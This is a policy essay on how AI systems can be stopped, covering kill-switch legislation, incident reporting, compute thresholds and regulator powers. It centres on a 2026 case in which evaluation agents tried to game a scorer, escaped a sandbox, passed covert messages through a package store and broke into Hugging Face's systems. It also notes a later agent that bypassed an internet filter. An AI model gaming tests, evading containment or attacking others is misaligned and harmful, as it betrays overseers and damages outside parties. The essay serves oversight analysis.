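Perez's data end in May 2026. A case two months later involved a large group of capable software agents, a kind of system mostly missing from the database.

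OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment designed to keep them off the internet, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Many agents that got stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and some used the same store to reach the internet. There they found exposed login details, which helped them break into Hugging Face's systems.

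Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

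The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to work out the answers, but they predicted that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and late that month an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

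A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the first board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

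The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on Saturday 11 July. Early on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By then, all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had gone. METR thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but does not know what. The largest setback to the attack may therefore not have been caused by anyone trying to stop it.

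Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July. It also asked the cloud company Modal to lock them out of a customer's rented machine, which they had been using as a base. Some agents noticed their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, and one posted the news on the message board.

Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, work that would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it had reported the attack to the police but did not know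 who was behind it.

OpenAI did not either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had protected its own systems but could not stop the test that was producing the agents. Agents then broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure. An alarm there on 19 July led responders to the test. They began stopping it about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

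The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June alarm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported the public announcement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

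OpenAI then took more than a week to finish the shutdown. It blocked the test on 20 July and had shut down all known work with the main model's family by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

Stopping the agents also did not remove the keys and code they had left in the shared store during the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found them there and used them to regain administrator access. Even if OpenAI had halted every agent involved in the attack on 13 July, the keys and code would still have been there.

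OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff will stop more harmless activity but miss less that is harmful, which is sensible for an internal test, where a needless pause does little harm. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that judgement when it already knew what to look for.

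METR's investigation cannot show whether OpenAI responded well, because it focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says it disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse it, using one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigation therefore gives some outside support to the account of the agents' behaviour, but the explanation of why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner comes mainly from OpenAI.

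### Developers that stop themselves

A developer that runs its own model can stop it without waiting for a court order. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist and antisemitic messages. Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users in June 2026, but because of a government order.

The summer's incidents led developers to pause much larger projects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, until 28 August.

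Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. An agent in training had got round a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It also announced a pause in all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards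 were in place.

Later that month, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This is better evidence that developers can restrain themselves, because OpenAI gave up a planned product before any customer had used it. The other pauses came after agents had got out of control.

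These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept a delay, even in a competitive market, but not that they will do so whenever they should. Outsiders hear about pauses that companies announce or journalists uncover, but seldom about times when staff considered a pause and decided against it. The decision of 27 June became public only because OpenAI published it after a much larger failure.

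Anthropic had already weakened its main promise to pause development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the company had committed to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

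A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and the world may be no safer. But the condition removes the commitment when the race is closest, which is also when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's pauses in the summer show that it can still stop work without a binding promise. However, they lasted weeks and covered part of its work, so they are weak evidence of whether it would halt a whole model while a rival was catching up.

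Some employees of frontier AI companies want more than voluntary pauses. In July 2026, 1,293 of them signed a call for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. Perez points out that slowing development is different from stopping a system that is already running. A company could train its next model more slowly and still be unable to find all the agents it launched last week.

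### Relying on victims and developers

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim, with a security team, AI that monitored for attacks and enough computing power to run a large model of its own. A small hospital might have none of these, and the commercial models that refused Hugging Face's requests might refuse the hospital's too. Other victims may not know about the harm or be able to stop it. Someone whom an algorithm wrongly marks as likely to reoffend may never see the score, and a household that pays more for electricity because automated companies are bidding against each other has no system it can switch off.

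Even a capable victim can usually protect only itself. Hugging Face could revoke its own credentials, but it could not inspect or halt OpenAI's tests. If the agents had moved on to another company, that company would have had to notice and stop them itself.

Developers can stop an AI system at its source if they run it themselves. But, as with decisions to release a model, they suffer only part of the harm from a mistake. Some of the damage from OpenAI's tests, for example, fell on Hugging Face. The 30-minute rule partly corrects this, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it, just as Anthropic changed its promise to pause.

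Victims and developers will probably continue to stop many harmful AI systems, because they are closest to the systems and can act fastest. The July case suggests that a shared duty to report such incidents promptly could help them. On 16 July, Hugging Face had a record of the attack and OpenAI had weeks of evidence that its agents were escaping their limits, but neither knew what the other had. A reporting duty might have connected them days earlier, without giving anyone a new power to shut systems down.

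## Why can a single rule be too crude?

A duty to report serious incidents would be a specific rule. Lawyers contrast rules with standards, which leave part of what the law requires to be decided after the event. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because drivers learn exactly what it means only when a court decides.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out beforehand what the law should require. Standards usually cost more to apply, because people must guess how a court will rule and the court must then settle each case. A rule is therefore the better choice when similar cases come up often. For example, if a rule costs $5 million more to write than a standard but saves $50,000 in each case,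 it is cheaper once there are more than 100 cases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

By this reasoning, rules suit routine matters. A rule can require every developer to test its shutdown mechanism once a month, and officials can check whether it did without holding a hearing. But a new kind of attack by a group of agents may happen only once, and lawmakers who tried to describe it in advance would probably get it wrong. Rules are also faster to apply. If officials have to argue about whether an agent's behaviour is unreasonable, the agent may copy itself to a hundred machines before they reach the right answer.

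Lawmakers have to choose what triggers a rule before they have seen the cases, so the trigger may catch harmless systems and miss harmful ones. Companies may adapt to the rule's wording, and technology may change until the trigger has little to do with the danger.

Some of these faults come from simplicity. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A speed limit could vary with the weather, the traffic and the time of day and still be a rule. The added detail would make the limit suit conditions better, but it would also make the rule harder to write and follow. Lawmakers can also add detail only for situations they foresee.

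### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. In the draft that Lieu published, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers a company only if it meets three tests:

- it operates an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices;
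- it offers that system to others, for example as a hosted service;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop the system from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The other three, which require no damage, are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

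Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. These fixed amounts would hurt some companies far more than others. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine could exceed its daily revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the larger fine for some time.

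Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January; otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it.

The coverage tests would sort some systems badly. For example, the bill would cover a protein-design program that cost $120 million to train and earns $600 million a year, even if it cannot act on the internet. But it would not cover an agent that manages the bank accounts of 5,000 companies if that agent cost $40 million to train. Read literally, the revenue test would also leave out any new system during its first calendar year on sale, because it would have earned nothing the year before. A regulator might treat a new version as the same system, but the bill does not settle this.

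The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is too broad in other respects. Suppose an AI customer-service agent learns that giving discounts improves its satisfaction scores, and starts offering them to customers. It is pursuing a goal that nobody intended, so its operator might have to report it to Homeland Security, even though the harm is minor.

The bill does provide a way to correct such problems. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after, taking account of what the systems can do and how companies release them. Congress would therefore write a rule and let an agency revise it. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses a standard, which relies more openly on judgement. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary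 of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

### The incident that prompted the bill

The Kill Switch bill appears to exclude the Hugging Face breach, because all four kinds of incident it covers must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the breach occurred during an internal evaluation, and adds that one of the models was unreleased. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

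A government lawyer could argue that the test was exempt but the break-in was not. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and by 11 July the agents were inside another company's systems, which OpenAI did not control. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. A company could therefore make a respectable case against a shutdown order.

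The model had not been released, but this is a smaller obstacle. OpenAI sells other models, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack, so OpenAI would probably count as a covered company. The bill defines a covered system by computing power alone, whether or not it has been released. But the bill would not cover a developer that had not yet offered any large model to the public, however dangerous its tests were.

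The exemption makes sense because researchers who study whether models resist shutdown deliberately create situations in which they might. Without it, each case of resistance would be a covered incident, and Homeland Security would receive thousands of reports about experiments that had gone as planned. The fault is in the drafting, and Congress could fix it by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. Developers would then have to report an incident like the July breach but not ordinary laboratory work.

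The 15-day deadline would be harder to defend as a way to stop runaway AI. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due on 4 August. By then the attack had been over for three weeks, and OpenAI had shut down the last version of the model involved. Such a report could help officials investigate and warn others, but a process that spreads within hours needs a much faster first alert. A short notice within a day, followed by a fuller report within 15 days, would serve both purposes.

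### Europe's stop button and the meaning of "property"

The European Union's AI Act contains a more literal off switch. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to let human overseers interrupt these systems with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring exams or assessing creditworthiness.

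A program that ranks job applications will therefore need a stop button, although a recruiter could usually ignore its ranking. An agent that tests software for security flaws is not covered unless somebody puts it to a listed use. A button may also satisfy the wording without stopping much, since halting an agent in one place may not end what it has started elsewhere. The phrase "safe state" works as a standard and helps here, because a regulator could say that an agent with half its work still running elsewhere has not reached one.

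The EU's duty to report serious incidents is a clearer example of a definition that no longer fits. According to DLA Piper (2025), these are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague or undefined.

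*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the law and AI research institute LawAI, traces the problem to a reused definition. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, then used it unchanged when they added duties for frontier models after ChatGPT appeared. The only part that might cover the Hugging Face breach is "serious harm to property", and "property" here appears to mean physical objects. On that reading, a developer need not report an agent that steals passwords or corrupts a database, as long as nothing physical is damaged and no other harm follows.

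According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems also considers how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is. Both are much harder to judge for a copied database, which its owner still has, than for a burnt warehouse.

The Commission has tried to close the gap for frontier models. Its guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, does much the same. LawAI thinks this interpretation fits the law's purpose and covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. But neither document binds the courts, and it is uncertain how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally.

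Companies' reporting has been mixed so far. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, about the Hugging Face breach. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. OpenAI had also announced the Hugging Face breach publicly, so its report is weak evidence that the duty to report would reveal a secret incident.

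American law has similar gaps. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena use the same breach to argue for stronger requirements to share information. California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, has four categories of reportable incident, and LawAI points out that three apply only after physical harm has happened. For instance, a developer must report the theft of a model's parameters only if the theft causes death or injury. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a standard few developers could apply with confidence.

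LawAI's main remedy is a better list of observable events. Developers would report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, any escape by a model from their controls and any theft of unreleased parameters, even if nobody was harmed. They would also report near misses that they considered important, and a state agency could add new categories without waiting for the legislature. Most of the proposal therefore consists of rules, with some room for judgement in cases that nobody has thought of yet.

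### Staying just under the line

Companies also change their behaviour once they know where a threshold is. Many French labour regulations apply once a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many French firms just below that size.

An AI developer could likewise stop training at $95 million. It could also keep a large model for internal use and sell a cheaper one trained on the large model's answers. The Kill Switch bill counts the revenue of affiliates, so a company cannot escape the rule by splitting its sales among subsidiaries. But the bill exempts testing, so a company could label more of its internal work as evaluation.

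Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies normally respond this way to rules based on risk categories. They design products to fit the categories, and harm moves to where fewer people are looking. Paz's argument is conceptual and uses no data, so it cannot show how often this happens with AI. The French findings are stronger evidence that thresholds change behaviour, but a firm with 49 employees is not necessarily worse for its workers than one with 50. Avoiding a threshold matters most when a developer can do so without giving up any dangerous capability.

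### How a threshold ages

That becomes easier every year. As developers find better training methods and chips improve, the same capability costs less to produce. If the cost of a capability starts at *C* and falls by a factor of *f* each year, it is *C*/*f*^*t* after *t* years. For a system that costs $100 million when a law takes effect:

| Years later | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
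|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |

After two years, a developer could build an equally capable system at a small fraction of the threshold, and an unchanged law would not cover it.

The threefold rate is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The estimated halving time ranged from five to 14 months, which puts the yearly fall anywhere from less than twofold to more than fivefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which has the same lead author, estimated a faster fall. These figures cover only better methods, so cheaper chips would make the cost in dollars fall even faster.

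Other researchers doubt that one rate applies to all models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) traced most past gains to improvements that help much more at large scale, and concluded that small models had progressed far more slowly than people assumed. If they are right, the last steps down the table, to systems that cost a few million dollars or less, may take longer than the formula implies.

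Lawmakers keep using such thresholds. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act uses the same number, as did a Utah bill that died in the state senate this year. If the number is wrong, all of these laws and bills share the error. LawAI expects models below the threshold to overtake today's frontier soon. It adds that public data do not reveal whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above the threshold. It proposes attaching the reporting duty to the developer, so that a company with one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models.

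The cost of a system also depends on what is counted. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The Kill Switch bill refers to the computing power used to develop a system, which could mean only the successful run or the failed experiments as well.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changeable for compute thresholds to work. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend them for a narrower purpose. Computing power is easy to measure and developers can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. The regulator should not use it alone to decide what the developer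 must then do.

Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument if the threshold is meant to find the newest and most capable models. Those will probably remain expensive, and the models that drop below the threshold will be older ones that people have had time to study. But a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into hospital networks, stays just as dangerous as it gets cheaper. A threshold meant to control that ability has to fall every year, and it covers more developers each time.

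### Automatic stops in the stock market

Simple rules have worked better on stock exchanges, where circuit breakers halt trading after prices fall by a fixed amount. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows why exchanges want circuit breakers and how they can fail.

According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Within about four and a half minutes the price fell by more than 5%, although each program did what its owner had set it to do. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to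 recover.

The larger circuit breaker, which covered the whole stock market, never operated. It required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the index fell by about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that trigger stopped applying at 2:30 pm, about 15 minutes before the crash. Some shares kept falling after the futures had recovered, and a few sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

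Regulators responded with tighter triggers, which took effect in 2013. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 in the afternoon. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Separate limits pause trading in any single share whose price moves too far too quickly.

The 7% trigger halted the market four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On three of those days the index ended lower than it had been at the halt, which is unsurprising because a 15-minute pause has no effect on a pandemic. A working group of exchanges and other market participants reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, they had only four halts to study, and nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

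Circuit breakers can also cause the panic they are supposed to prevent. If traders expect a halt, they may hurry to sell before it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a breaker makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely as prices near the threshold. This may have happened in China in January 2016, when the country introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and a full closure at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. Three days later it closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

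Fixed thresholds in financial markets have become outdated too. The first US circuit breakers, introduced in 1988, halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. By October 1997, share prices had risen so much that a 550-point fall, enough to close the market under a revised rule, was only about 7%. Exchanges switched to percentages the next year, and the problem largely disappeared. Lawmakers could also set a relative threshold for AI, for example by covering every model close in capability to the best one available, but they would first need an agreed measure of capability.

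### Does AI have anything like a price?

Circuit breakers are possible because a share index is public, changes every second and means the same thing to everyone. It also comes close to measuring what regulators worry about, a sudden fall in prices. A wrongful stop does little harm, because trading resumes automatically after 15 minutes.

No single number shows when to stop an AI system. Training cost is set when the system is built, often months earlier, and stays the same whether the system is writing poetry or attacking a bank. The number of agents running, how often they use their tools and how much they spend do change from minute to minute, but by these measures a busy day at an online shop might look much like an attack.

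In narrower settings, though, a rule can be tied to a specific event. Agents in a sandbox should never reach the internet, so a developer could halt any test in which one does, without asking whether the agent is dangerous. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people on call in June relied on their judgement rather than on a rule like this. A rule that halted the test in May until somebody had closed the route might have prevented the attack. It would also have halted some harmless tests, but those delays would have mattered little.

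These rules work best where normal activity is easy to describe. A payments company could cap an agent's hourly spending, and a cloud provider could freeze an account that suddenly rents a thousand machines. The rules offer little protection when an agent's harmful actions look like its ordinary work. An agent that manages a company's email has to send messages to strangers, and simply counting those messages does not show which are fraudulent.

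### Limits that a rival can check

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, prefers simple rules for a different reason. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he argues that a worldwide limit on AI must be hard and as unambiguous as possible if anyone is to verify and enforce it. He is discussing development he thinks governments should prohibit, above all a runaway to superintelligence. For powerful systems that society merely has to manage, he accepts that there will be many grey areas and wants strong institutions to deal with them.

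Aguirre proposes two caps. One would limit the total computation behind any AI model's output to 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in SB 53. The other would limit the speed at which a system runs to 10^20 operations a second. Developers would have to report any model above 1% of either cap. He compares advanced chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to make. A handful of companies control the chip supply, so inspectors would need only their cooperation. The chips could also record how much work they had done, block connections to unapproved chips or stop when a licence expired.

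A specific rule is easier to check than a broad promise, which is a strong argument for using one in a treaty between rivals. If the United States and China each promised to develop AI responsibly, neither could tell whether the other was keeping its promise, and each would have an incentive to cheat first. If they agreed to limit computation instead, each could check the other's compliance through chip records and inspections, without seeing its models or data. The argument is weaker inside one country, where a regulator can demand documents, question staff and test the model itself.

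Aguirre acknowledges that computation is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. He also accepts that a cap might have to fall as methods improve, or that computation might stop being a useful measure. At the slower rate in the table, a developer could match the capability of a 10^27-operation model after two years with about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. At the faster rate, it would need about 2.8 × 10^25. To keep that capability out of reach, governments would have to divide the cap by nine or by 36. Aguirre allows for this by making the caps adjustable, but the United States and China would then have to agree on every adjustment, and each would know which of its own projects the new cap would stop.

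## What can a regulator with broad powers do that a rule cannot?

A national regulator can tighten a limit without asking a rival government. If it has broad powers, it can also judge an AI system itself, not just whether the system meets the limit. That lets it correct some of the bad guesses lawmakers make when they write rules in advance, but it can also judge badly, especially when it knows less than the company it is judging.

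### Seven powers

The mildest power is to demand information. A reporting rule covers only the events it lists, so a company need not report anything it thinks falls outside the wording, but a regulator can ask about those events too. For example, an official who read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July 2026 could have asked every large developer whether its agents had recently escaped from a test, and OpenAI would have had to answer.

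Companies may give wrong answers, so a regulator also needs the power to enter their premises and test their systems. Inspectors who can examine a system don't have to rely on a proxy such as its training cost. They could look at an agent that was cheap to train but manages thousands of companies' bank accounts, and leave an expensive protein-design program alone. They can also change the test when companies learn to game it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road, and Volkswagen confessed in 2015 after US regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

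That threat worked because Volkswagen needed approval before it could sell the cars. Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that its product is safe enough, and the regulator can change the conditions as dangerous capabilities get cheaper. The regulator can also take the licence away. California suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. The United States has no such system for frontier models, and Perez notes that a June 2026 executive order on AI security expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing. Licensing every AI product would be absurd, so lawmakers would still need a threshold for who must apply.

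A rule usually prescribes one response when it is triggered, whereas a regulator can order a slowdown when a stop would be excessive. In December 2023, the US road-safety regulator used a recall of about two million Teslas to address a weakness in their driver-assistance feature. Tesla sent the cars a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and they all stayed on the road. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many agents a company runs, how often they use their tools or which customers have access, while investigators find out what is wrong.

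A regulator can go further and suspend a product, even one that no lawmaker foresaw. Reed and colleagues recount that in March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT because it was putting personal data in its answers without a legal basis. The European data protection law behind the order dates from 2016, before any such product existed, but its general principles covered ChatGPT.

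A rich enough company can pay a fixed fine and carry on breaking the law. A permanent order to withdraw the product removes that option, provided that somebody can enforce it. Under the EU's AI Act, the penalty for defying such an order is another fine, although its maximum grows with the company's turnover.

Finally, a regulator can set conditions for restarting. A stock exchange reopens 15 minutes after a circuit breaker trips, whether or not the cause has gone away. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, it set no date for the aircraft's return but required airlines to modify the batteries by an approved method first. In Italy, OpenAI made changes that the authority had asked for and restored ChatGPT after about four weeks.

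Few regulators hold all seven powers, and some can use them only with a court's help. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a judge to order it. Under the Clean Air Act, the US environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court would be impractical. European law on major industrial hazards goes further and requires governments to ban a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

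### Four questions for any stop

Perez argues that a law on stopping any technology has to answer four questions:

- What can people interrupt, at which point, and with what risk of further harm?
- Who may order the interruption?
- What evidence justifies it?
- Whose knowledge counts in deciding?

Stopping an escalator is easy because anyone can see the danger and press the button. In a chemical plant, trained operators must shut the process down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause the release they want to prevent. The person who notices the danger may not be able to act on it. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

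With AI agents, the organisation that knows about a problem often lacks the power to stop it everywhere. Suppose a hospital notices that an agent is altering prescriptions. The hospital can stop using the agent, but it can't make other hospitals stop. The developer could withdraw the model everywhere, but it hasn't seen the patients' records. A regulator may have authority over both the hospital and the developer but know nothing about the problem.

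Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies to see how far existing law deals with this. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The proportion is a little misleading, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws about companion chatbots, which were never likely to deal with runaway agents. But even the seven have large gaps.

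Only three of them provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The EU AI Act requires a "stop" button but leaves its use to companies, and no public authority may press it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. But no particular agency is responsible for doing so, and the recipient can refuse for good cause. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a state agency can also order a suspension or recall.

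The laws are even weaker on evidence. Under the EU AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it may create a risk even when used as instructed. The supplier writes those instructions and knows most about the system's faults. Airlines also depend on manufacturers, but they can use their own engineers and flight data to challenge what a manufacturer tells them, whereas a hospital usually cannot inspect the model it uses.

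Perez would give organisations such as hospitals and banks access to the supplier's testing procedures and have them report serious incidents to the supplier and the authority at the same time. If they presented credible evidence that a system should be stopped, the authority would have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Hospitals and banks could then warn the authority about problems, but no single one could halt a system that others rely on.

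### Power over the computers underneath

None of the forty instruments gives anyone power over the servers, chips or electricity that an agent runs on. Perez therefore proposes an emergency power over computing infrastructure. The agency that oversees an AI system could order cloud companies, model-hosting services and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt a specified activity if this was necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm.

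Each order would have to identify the activity, limit disruption to other customers and give reasons. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. It would also state the conditions for resuming the activity and who could certify that they had been met. Anyone affected could get a prompt review. Because a halt may need several companies to act together, they would have to agree on an interruption plan before the system went into use.

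This would close a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, whose orders apply only to the company operating the AI. It would also make cooperation mandatory. In July, Hugging Face had to rely on the cloud company Modal to cooperate voluntarily. Voluntary help is less dependable when more companies are involved. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a coalition against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. One participant later said the coalition couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit.

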